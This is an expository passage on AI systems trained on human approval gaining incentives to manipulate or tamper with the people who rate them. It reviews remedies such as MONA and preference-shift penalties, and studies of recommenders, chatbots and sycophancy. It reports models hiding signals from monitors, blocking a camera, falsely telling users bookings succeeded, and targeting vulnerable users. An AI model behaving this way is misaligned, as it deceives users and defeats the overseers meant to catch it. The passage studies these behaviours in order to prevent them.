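The method assumes that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Some actions raise only their own ratings. For example, if an assistant's flattery makes a user fonder of flattery, the user will rate flattery higher but honest advice the same. In the invented example, tampering that adds 10 only to ratings of tampering would average 5, against 1 for work. If the agent tampered less than a tenth of the time, that average would fall below 1 and work would again have the higher rating. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method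 can still work despite such actions, as long as the agent rarely tries them.

The supervisor must also judge actions whose results never occur, which is harder than judging real ones.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

Designers can also leave the influence in the score and charge the agent for it. They predict how a user's preferences would develop under the proposed recommendations and under some reference policy. They then subtract a penalty for the difference:

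score = expected engagement − λ × (distance from the natural course of preferences),

where λ sets the price. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies penalties in simulation, where one recommender's score by users' starting preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its score by their preferences at the time fell from 7.49 to 5.28.

A penalty can prevent accidental influence, which the path-specific method ignores. In the example where mood has no effect on clicks, the recommender gains nothing from agitating the user, but inflammatory posts still score 0.6 and neutral posts 0.4. A penalty above 0.2 for agitating the user makes neutral posts the better choice. If the penalty is below 0.2, the recommender still shows inflammatory posts.

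The drawback is that the user's preferences now affect the score directly, so the agent has a reason to control them. If a friend introduces the user to jazz and the forecast did not include this change, the agent may score higher by steering the user back to their old music. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt instead want an agent that does not use people's preferences as a means to an end, and such an agent does not try to keep those preferences constant.

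### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

A short horizon removes the gain from influence that pays off later, but it also stops an agent from learning useful long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep such plans by having an overseer judge how useful each action will be. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training maximises this step's reward and all later rewards, while MONA maximises only

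r_instant + r_approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step. It gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is a later reward that the overseer did not foresee.

A theorem in the paper shows that when the agent chooses an action at step i, it has a control incentive on the state, reward and approval at that step, but not on any later state or reward. Under ordinary training, it has a control incentive on all of them. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

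Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks in which an agent could corrupt its own evaluation. In the first, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

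The second task was to judge invented loan applications without using nationality. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and the sign of their cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model rewrote each application with the nationality removed, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide a signal of nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It neutrally described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left over. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

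The third was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. With a longer horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in only one.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. One variation of the loan task based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through tone, because this improved the copy's decisions. An overseer who waits to see whether a plan works therefore brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

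MONA also doesn't prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe. They recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge and using other methods to improve that judgement. Their tests show that MONA can prevent an agent from tampering with an evaluation, but they did not test whether it prevents an agent from changing what people want.

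An AI trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it may miss good plans that people can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled expert players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they expected people to detect and correct. They see it as preparation for more capable systems.

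### Influence without an incentive

Designs that cut a path remove a reason for the AI to influence people, but it can still influence them. Whether that influence matters depends on what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. Something is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare something delicate but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but withstands random fumbling.

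They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face persuasion from many directions. Their own simulation shows how this hypothesis could fail. They also describe a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender that optimises only for interest would radicalise this user, even though it gains nothing from the change. One example can show that something is unstable, but they see no general way to prove stability.

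Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can rely on accidental influence being mild, and that doubt applies here. Path-specific objectives are most convincing for things that are easy to isolate, such as the program that calculates a reward. A person's tastes are harder to isolate from a system built to show that person things.

### What designers have to know and decide

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into a diagram's variables. Their method also requires designers to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs and moods. The protection can fail if designers overlook part of that state. For example, if they label a user's opinions as delicate but forget the user's loneliness, a companion chatbot could still have an incentive to keep the user away from friends.

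They describe choosing what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision. They made one such decision in their experiment by letting the service cultivate users' loyalty. That seems fair when the loyalty comes from good service, but the same variable would also cover a user who has become dependent on the service.

Some useful influence works by changing things that designers want to protect. Suppose a tutor earns a point for each of ten questions that a student answers correctly. The student can answer four alone, six with hints and nine after a lesson. If designers label the student's knowledge as delicate and hold it fixed, the lesson earns only four points in the altered model while hints still earn six, so the tutor gives hints. If they treat knowledge as robust, the tutor teaches, and they can still protect the student's political opinions. But they have to decide what to protect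 before they know everything the tutor might teach.

MONA differs here because an overseer who expects the lesson to help can approve it. The overseer then decides which influence is good, so the agent has a reason to sway that decision. The same applies to decoupled approval when the supervisor is the person the agent is teaching.

If designers cut every causal path that runs from an agent's actions through people to its objective, they would also remove the agent's reasons to protect those people. In the off-switch game, the robot keeps a person alive and informed because the person's decision improves its result. If the designers hold that person's survival fixed in the altered model, the robot gains nothing by killing or rescuing them.

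### Whether a trained network follows the diagram

A diagram shows what an optimal agent would gain, but training may produce a different agent. Uesato and colleagues found a small example in their own work. Their Q-learning agent needs a correction because it asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the same feedback led to tampering in 19 per cent of episodes instead of 12. A diagram of the feedback alone would not have shown this difference, so they analyse the learning procedure step by step.

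A network may also acquire aims that its training did not directly reward. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained with a short horizon could still learn to plan ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't guarantee against this. They say it only removes the encouragement from reinforcement learning, and that a model with a strong "character" from other training might still pursue multi-step schemes. Everitt and colleagues' results on reward tampering likewise cover only the objective, not whether a trained model adopts it.

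Ordinary training rewards a network each time it happens to benefit from changing someone, so even accidental successes become habits. These designs can stop that reinforcement when their assumptions hold, but they can't remove habits learned elsewhere, such as manipulative ways of writing from the internet.

### Which incentives each design removes

In the table, "removed" means that the agent no longer gains by affecting that aspect of people's lives, if the assumptions in the last column hold. In every row, the agent may still affect people by accident.

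| Design | Life | Desires | Learning | Options | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | The predictions describe the original user, the model stays fixed, and so does the number of posts |
| Path-specific objective | Removed if labelled delicate | Removed if labelled delicate | Removed if labelled delicate | Removed if labelled delicate | Designers have a correct causal model and a sensible default, and the delicate state is stable |
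| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Remains | Remains where desires affect what people do | Removed | Removed only for the option to correct the agent | The reward function has no direct effect on the world and scores only states |
| Decoupled approval | Removed as a means to later ratings | Removed if the change raises all ratings equally | Removed if tampering raises all ratings equally | Removed as a means to later ratings | The supervisor can accurately judge actions that the agent does not take |
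| Preference-shift penalty | Remains | Reduced, with a new reason to keep desires on their forecast course | Remains | Remains | The forecast is accurate and the penalty is large enough |
| MONA | Removed as a means to later reward | Removed beyond the present step | Removed beyond the present step | Removed as a means to later reward | The overseer can judge each step, and approval does not depend on real outcomes |

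## What has been measured in recommender systems and language models

A human-dependent objective changes people in practice only if training rewards influence over people, a system learns to exert that influence, the system is capable of it, and real people change as a result. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately. The early experiments on recommenders, from 2020 to 2023, used simulated users, whose preferences researchers can read directly.

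### Learners that were meant to be short-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a system learns to use a means of influence that its designers meant it to ignore. In their simplest test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
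|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers set the agent to maximize only the current step's reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its situation later, as a recommender does when it spends time changing someone's tastes.

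Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Many learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, in which copies of the best agents regularly replace the worst. An agent that has been cooperating has a higher reward when the agents are compared, so the procedure copies it, even though no single agent plans ahead. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

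Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in three of five runs without any population. In those runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly received the reward for cooperating after it had cooperated and the reward for defecting after it had defected, so cooperation could look as good as defection. Designs that rely on a short horizon therefore cannot assume that setting one is enough to make the agent behave short-sightedly.

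Krueger and colleagues then ran 20 trials in a simulated news service that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to test path-specific objectives. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically accounted for almost all visits.

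The researchers built the users' growing interest and loyalty into the simulation, so the experiment can't show that real readers behave this way. It does show the effect of the training method, because both kinds of recommender served the same simulated users. When recommenders were less than about 60 per cent accurate, users changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training, but above that level they changed more.

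### Tastes that are convenient for the recommender

*Hidden Incentives* changed the training method and kept the horizon short. The 2022 paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* instead compared short and long horizons. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. The simulation follows a model from economics. Users drift towards tastes they expect the service to satisfy, but try to avoid changes that would leave them much worse off as judged by their present tastes. The researchers also made users with tastes near 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

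The table shows how the same recommendations score under three sets of tastes. The researchers produced the last set by showing users random content, and use it to approximate how tastes would change naturally.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
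| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement but did worst on the other two scores. The short-horizon one also shifted people's tastes, though less. The penalised recommenders have the highest sums partly because the researchers trained them on the same three scores, so the sums are evidence that the penalty worked as designed, but not that users were better off.

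A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 records of users' choices, each ten steps long. They then used the network in place of users to train new recommenders. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the network estimated a total score of 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For the one without a penalty, it estimated 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that did more to change people, so a company that relied on such estimates could underestimate the damage where it was greatest.

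The paper states that its authors chose the set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. Its results therefore show how the incentive works and how one might detect it, but not how common it is.

### Polarising users in order to predict them

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The recommender can influence partisan users by showing them posts from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule simplifies findings from social media research that exposure to opposing views sometimes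 increased polarisation.

The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For about the first quarter of the posts, it inferred the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The one centrist in the training group could not be polarised, and the recommender showed that user centrist posts. It used the same three phases on users who were not in the training group.

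As an invented example, suppose the strong left user has a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one then loses 0.3 expected clicks. If it raises the chance of a click on later left-wing posts from 0.40 to 0.44, the recommender makes up the loss after eight of them. Showing the right-wing post therefore increases expected total clicks early in a session of 30 posts but not near the end.

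Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, so their result shows more about the best policy in their simulation than about what a commercial recommender would find. Polarising users also brought little advantage. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned a similar total. Yet the system repeatedly returned to the polarising strategy when it was retrained. A company could have given up that strategy and lost little, but nothing in the objective would have indicated that it should.

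In all three simulations, the researchers decided how users would respond. The results are good evidence that learning algorithms find and use ways to influence users when doing so helps achieve their objectives. Whether influencing real people would help depends on how easily they change.

### Changing real feeds during the 2020 election

Meta and outside academics tested this last link on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) summarises three experiments in which the researchers altered consenting users' feeds for three months. None of the changes significantly affected political polarisation, ideological extremity or opinions of the candidates.

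*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most changed what people saw. The experiment included 23,377 Facebook users and moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the treated group's feeds. These posts made up 36.2 per cent of what treated users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Treated users also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. They engaged less with like-minded posts in total, but were more likely to engage with the ones they saw.

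The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes that they had specified in advance. The experiment was precise enough to rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on each measure. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would rule out a change of 2.4 points or more, but not a change of 1 or 2. The effects did not vary significantly with people's ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy or previous exposure to like-minded content.

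Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, which comes closer to switching the recommender off. Another experiment removed reshared posts. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, collects the figures for Facebook.

| Change to the feed | Share of posts from like-minded sources | Other changes in what people saw | Polarisation |
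|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources moved down | 53.7% → 36.2% | Less uncivil content and less from repeat spreaders of misinformation | No measurable effect |
| Newest posts first | 53.7% → 48.1% | Over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, almost half as much uncivil content | No significant effect |
| No reshared posts | 53.7% → 51.1% | Less political news, and a fall in untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% | No significant effect |

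People given the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. Iyer reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. So even where ranking has no detectable effect on people's politics, it strongly affects how much they use a service, which is what matters to a company that measures success by engagement.

In a related experiment, researchers randomly assigned some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effects on polarisation were again close to zero, though people who deactivated took less part in politics online.

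### How far the null results reach

The people in these experiments had already used ranked feeds for years. If ranking had changed their views earlier, three months of a different feed might not have changed them back. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents in 2021, raised a version of this objection in an interview with Stars and Stripes (2023). She said that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had joined very large groups that would fill their feeds with problematic posts even in chronological order. She also noted that Meta already had some of its strictest election measures in place, many of which it withdrew afterwards.

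Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could affect which posts the friends saw and passed on. The people who agreed to take part were also unusually heavy users. The control group in the reshares experiment spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user, and the researchers used weights to correct for such differences. Meta could not block publication and the academics had the final say on the analysis, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

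The measured outcomes were also narrow. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, and news made up about another 7 per cent, with some overlap possible. A recommender that gains from changing people has more opportunity to do so through the rest of the feed, for example by encouraging a taste for short videos or a habit of checking the phone. None of the attitude measures would have detected such changes.

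The null results are still strong evidence against the simple claim that ranked feeds quickly make people more partisan and that a different feed reverses the effect. They give less support to any claim about the incentive itself, because the researchers did not vary the objective that Facebook's ranking system optimized or how many steps ahead it optimized.

### Experiments that reordered feeds or switched ranking on

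Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found some effects on attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Over ten days, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 consenting users. People who saw fewer of them felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

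The 2020 experiments could have missed a change of that size. The intervention was also more specific, targeting hostile posts rather than everything from like-minded sources. The result shows that the order of posts can slightly change real people's feelings, at least briefly. It doesn't show that X's own ranking had learned to do this, since the researchers chose the direction of the change.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the effects of switching between a chronological and a ranked feed depend on the direction of the switch. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged, and some of their political opinions became more conservative, for example on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Users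 who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch had a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

The researchers found a likely reason for the difference. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. This is to be expected if Haugen's objection is right, and it makes the lack of change after switching an algorithm off weaker evidence that the algorithm had no effect. But the finding comes from another platform with a different owner, so it does not show that Facebook's ranking had already had this effect.

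### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots can adapt what they write to each user, which gives them more ways to win approval than a recommender that only selects posts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns to use these extra ways. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, in repeated rounds on feedback from simulated users.

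In each round, the model talked to users in thousands of situations, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to give answers like those in the first group more often and answers like those in the second less often. They used about 128,000 opening prompts of four kinds in total.

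| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to continue | Encourage it, in some cases with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | Not being told about the failure, which the user can't see | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
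| Asking whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The researchers found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 27 billion parameters.

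As in the recommender simulations, much of the incentive was built in. The booking system always failed, and users who took the harmful action always had a good time. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but they did not build in the model's behaviour. The model had to produce the rewarded answers by chance, and many of those answers went against its earlier safety training.

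### When only one user in fifty is vulnerable

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the users with personal problems into a vulnerable group who would reward this behaviour and a second group who would not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with the rest.

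A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate good advice 5 and harmful encouragement 9.

| The model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 7.94 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 8.02 |

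Targeting has the highest average satisfaction however few vulnerable users there are, provided the model can identify them. The gain over good advice is only 0.08 points, so a company watching that average would hardly notice it.

In the experiment, the model was given a short profile of each user. Profiles of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. This made vulnerable users easy to recognize, although the researchers report that the result also held when the profiles did not describe them as gullible. Many chatbots now keep a memory of their users, which could supply similar clues.

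This experiment tests whether a model learns to exploit people who are already vulnerable. The simulated users did not become more vulnerable over time, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. The advice conversations come closest to tampering, because the model changed what an undecided user did.

### Remedies that hid the problem

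The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the model improved on standard safety tests, which could give a company false confidence.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, a filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking. A question such as whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather is much harder to recognise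 as a trick than a false claim is.

Filtering failed in another way when users talked about personal problems or politics. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned from borderline ones that passed, and then produced answers the filter would have rejected. An agent similarly learned to evade the tampering detector of Uesato and colleagues.

Existing tests rarely detected the behaviour in the trained models. Training on approval often made no difference to their toxicity or sycophancy scores, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. General tests don't contain the specific cues that trigger the behaviour, so an outside examiner without access to the training conversations would probably miss it.

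Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning privately before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's words, and it often expressed willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

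All conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with shorter runs. The experiment therefore does not test the theorem that a long enough horizon favours influence, and it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

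### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's offline tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

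This is the clearest case in which an objective that depends on human choices appears to have trained a deployed system to please people in ways that were bad for them. It was an accident, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's memory and data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't report whether users' beliefs or wishes changed during those days.

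### What sycophancy does to people

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured some of those effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, they compared the effects of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers about conflicts with other people. One experiment used live conversations about a conflict from the participant's own life.

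People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is evidence that sycophantic answers change real people, and that training on those people's ratings would reward such answers. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions straight after the exchange, so they can't show whether the changes last.

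In *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used an AI system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, for signs that a user might come to see reality less accurately, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, which were more common in personal matters such as relationships. In some, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

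Such conversations also received higher approval ratings than others. This matches what Cheng and colleagues found in a controlled setting, and suggests that the incentive exists outside the laboratory. However, the researchers measured the potential for harm from transcripts and could not follow people to see what happened to them. The rate is low, but services with hundreds of millions of users would produce many such conversations. The low rate also fits the experiment in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, which suggests that the problem would be confined to a small minority.

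### Persuasion as a capability

A system with an incentive to influence people also needs the ability to do so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants and measured how much the conversations changed people's opinions. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both made more difference than adapting arguments to the individual or using a larger model.

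The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers had not rewarded deception, so the loss of accuracy was a side effect of rewarding persuasion.

This is strong evidence that language models can change real people's opinions, and that training can make them better at it. But the researchers told these models to persuade, so it is not evidence that ordinary products have an incentive to do so. A chatbot trained on approval might have no incentive to change someone's view on taxation, because it would get more approval by agreeing with that view, as the simulated political conversations showed.

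### The experiment that is missing

The table sets out how far each body of evidence supports the four links.

| Evidence | Training rewards influence | The system learns to exert it | The system is capable of it | Real people change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated recommenders | Built in | Yes | Built in | Not tested |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Not tested | Not tested | Large effect on time spent | No detectable change in polarisation |
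| X feeds, 2023 and later | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for some attitudes | Small changes over days or weeks |
| Williams and colleagues | Mostly built in | Yes | Only with simulated users | Not tested |
| GPT-4o update | Probably | Probably | Not measured | Not measured |
| Experiments on sycophancy | Yes, if ratings are the reward | Not tested | Yes | Yes, straight afterwards |
| Claude conversations | Suggested by higher ratings | Not tested | Suggested by transcripts | Not measured |
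| Experiments on persuasion | Yes, by design | Yes, when trained to persuade | Yes | Yes |

Every link has some support, but from different systems and different kinds of influence. The evidence is strongest for sycophancy, where people reward answers that confirm what they already think. It is much weaker for the case most of the theory describes, where a system gradually changes what people want because their new wants are easier to satisfy. None of these studies tracks real people's preferences over time while a system trains on their long-term feedback.

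Such an experiment could randomly assign consenting users of a chatbot or recommender to either a version that keeps learning from their satisfaction over many months or one that stays fixed. The researchers would record what people wanted at the start and measure it again at intervals, without relying on the clicks and ratings that train the system. For example, they could look at the choices people make elsewhere, or ask people what they would like to want.

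Rising satisfaction alone would not show that the learning version had influenced its users, because it might be getting better at its job. Suppose that after a year its users rate it 8, while users of the fixed version rate theirs 7. The researchers could then give the learning version to people who had spent the year with the fixed one. If they also rate it 8, it has probably improved, but if they rate it 7, much of the gain may have come from changes in the first group, though the system may also have adapted to those particular people. To separate these explanations, the researchers could compare how each group rates the same set of answers, written before the experiment began.

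The experiment would have to be large. Nyhan and colleagues needed more than 23,000 people to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations, and an influence that mattered only for 2 per cent of users would barely change the average. Researchers would need to look for changes within small groups, which they could not always identify beforehand. They would also need participants' consent to an experiment that might change what they want, and a rule for stopping it that did not depend on whether participants were by then happy to continue.

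## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

Even if an experiment showed that a chatbot had changed what its users want, the researchers would still have to decide whether the change was objectionable. People consult doctors, teachers and friends partly because the advice may change their minds. A smoker who learns how likely cigarettes are to kill him may stop wanting them, and an assistant that never changed what people want would be of little use.

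The designs that remove an AI's reasons to influence people all face the problem of telling manipulation from legitimate influence. An assistant penalized for shifting preferences gets the same penalty for a true warning as for an equally effective lie. Under path-specific objectives and MONA, designers or overseers have to decide which influence to allow.

Four cases help in comparing the proposed criteria.

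- A doctor tells a patient the true risks of smoking, hoping that he will stop, and he loses the wish to smoke.
- A seller truthfully explains that a drug is addictive and hopes to gain a regular customer. The customer tries it, craves it, and is glad to have discovered it.
- A teacher rephrases an explanation of evolution until a pupil understands it, and the pupil then wants to study biology.
- A news feed silently drops political stories because users scroll past them. Some users who would otherwise have followed politics lose interest in it.

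Most people would accept what the doctor and the teacher do and object to what the seller does. The feed is harder to judge.

### Influence that people cannot see

The most influential theory in digital ethics defines manipulation as hidden influence. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* traces it to 2019 work by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to AI, defining manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

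Carroll, Chan and colleagues gave a more detailed definition in 2023. They found that earlier definitions depend on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm to the person. A system has an incentive if changing the person would help it meet its objective. It has intent if it can be understood as planning to change them. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.

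Their own definition uses the first three. They call a system manipulative when it behaves as if it were deliberately and secretly trying to change people because the change would serve its objective. The definition doesn't require harm, so a system that tricked someone into exercising would still count as manipulative.

By this definition, none of the four cases is manipulation. The doctor, the seller and the teacher all mean to change someone, but they do it openly. Users can't see what the feed leaves out, but the feed gains nothing when they lose interest in politics. The seller's conduct would count as manipulation if the seller concealed that the drug was addictive, but not if the seller admitted it.

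According to Cardiff University, several philosophers have objected that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. A person can recognise that a friend is playing on their guilt and still give in. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore treats covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires.

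Intent is also hard to apply to machines. The EU's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques that someone uses "purposefully", which raises the question of what purpose means for an AI system. Treating a system as if it planned its behaviour helps separate a systematic pattern from an accident. But *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) warns that unintended manipulation by AI may be a much greater threat than people deliberately using AI to manipulate others.

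Another approach is to examine the method of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulative outputs as those likely to change people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade their decision-making. It draws on bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses a person's reasoning and influence that works against it through emotions the person is aware of. One adviser can mix good and bad methods, as when a fitness coach gives sound advice but also shames clients about their bodies.

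Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. Under such standards, a chatbot might have to avoid the kind of shaming that clients tolerate from a human coach.

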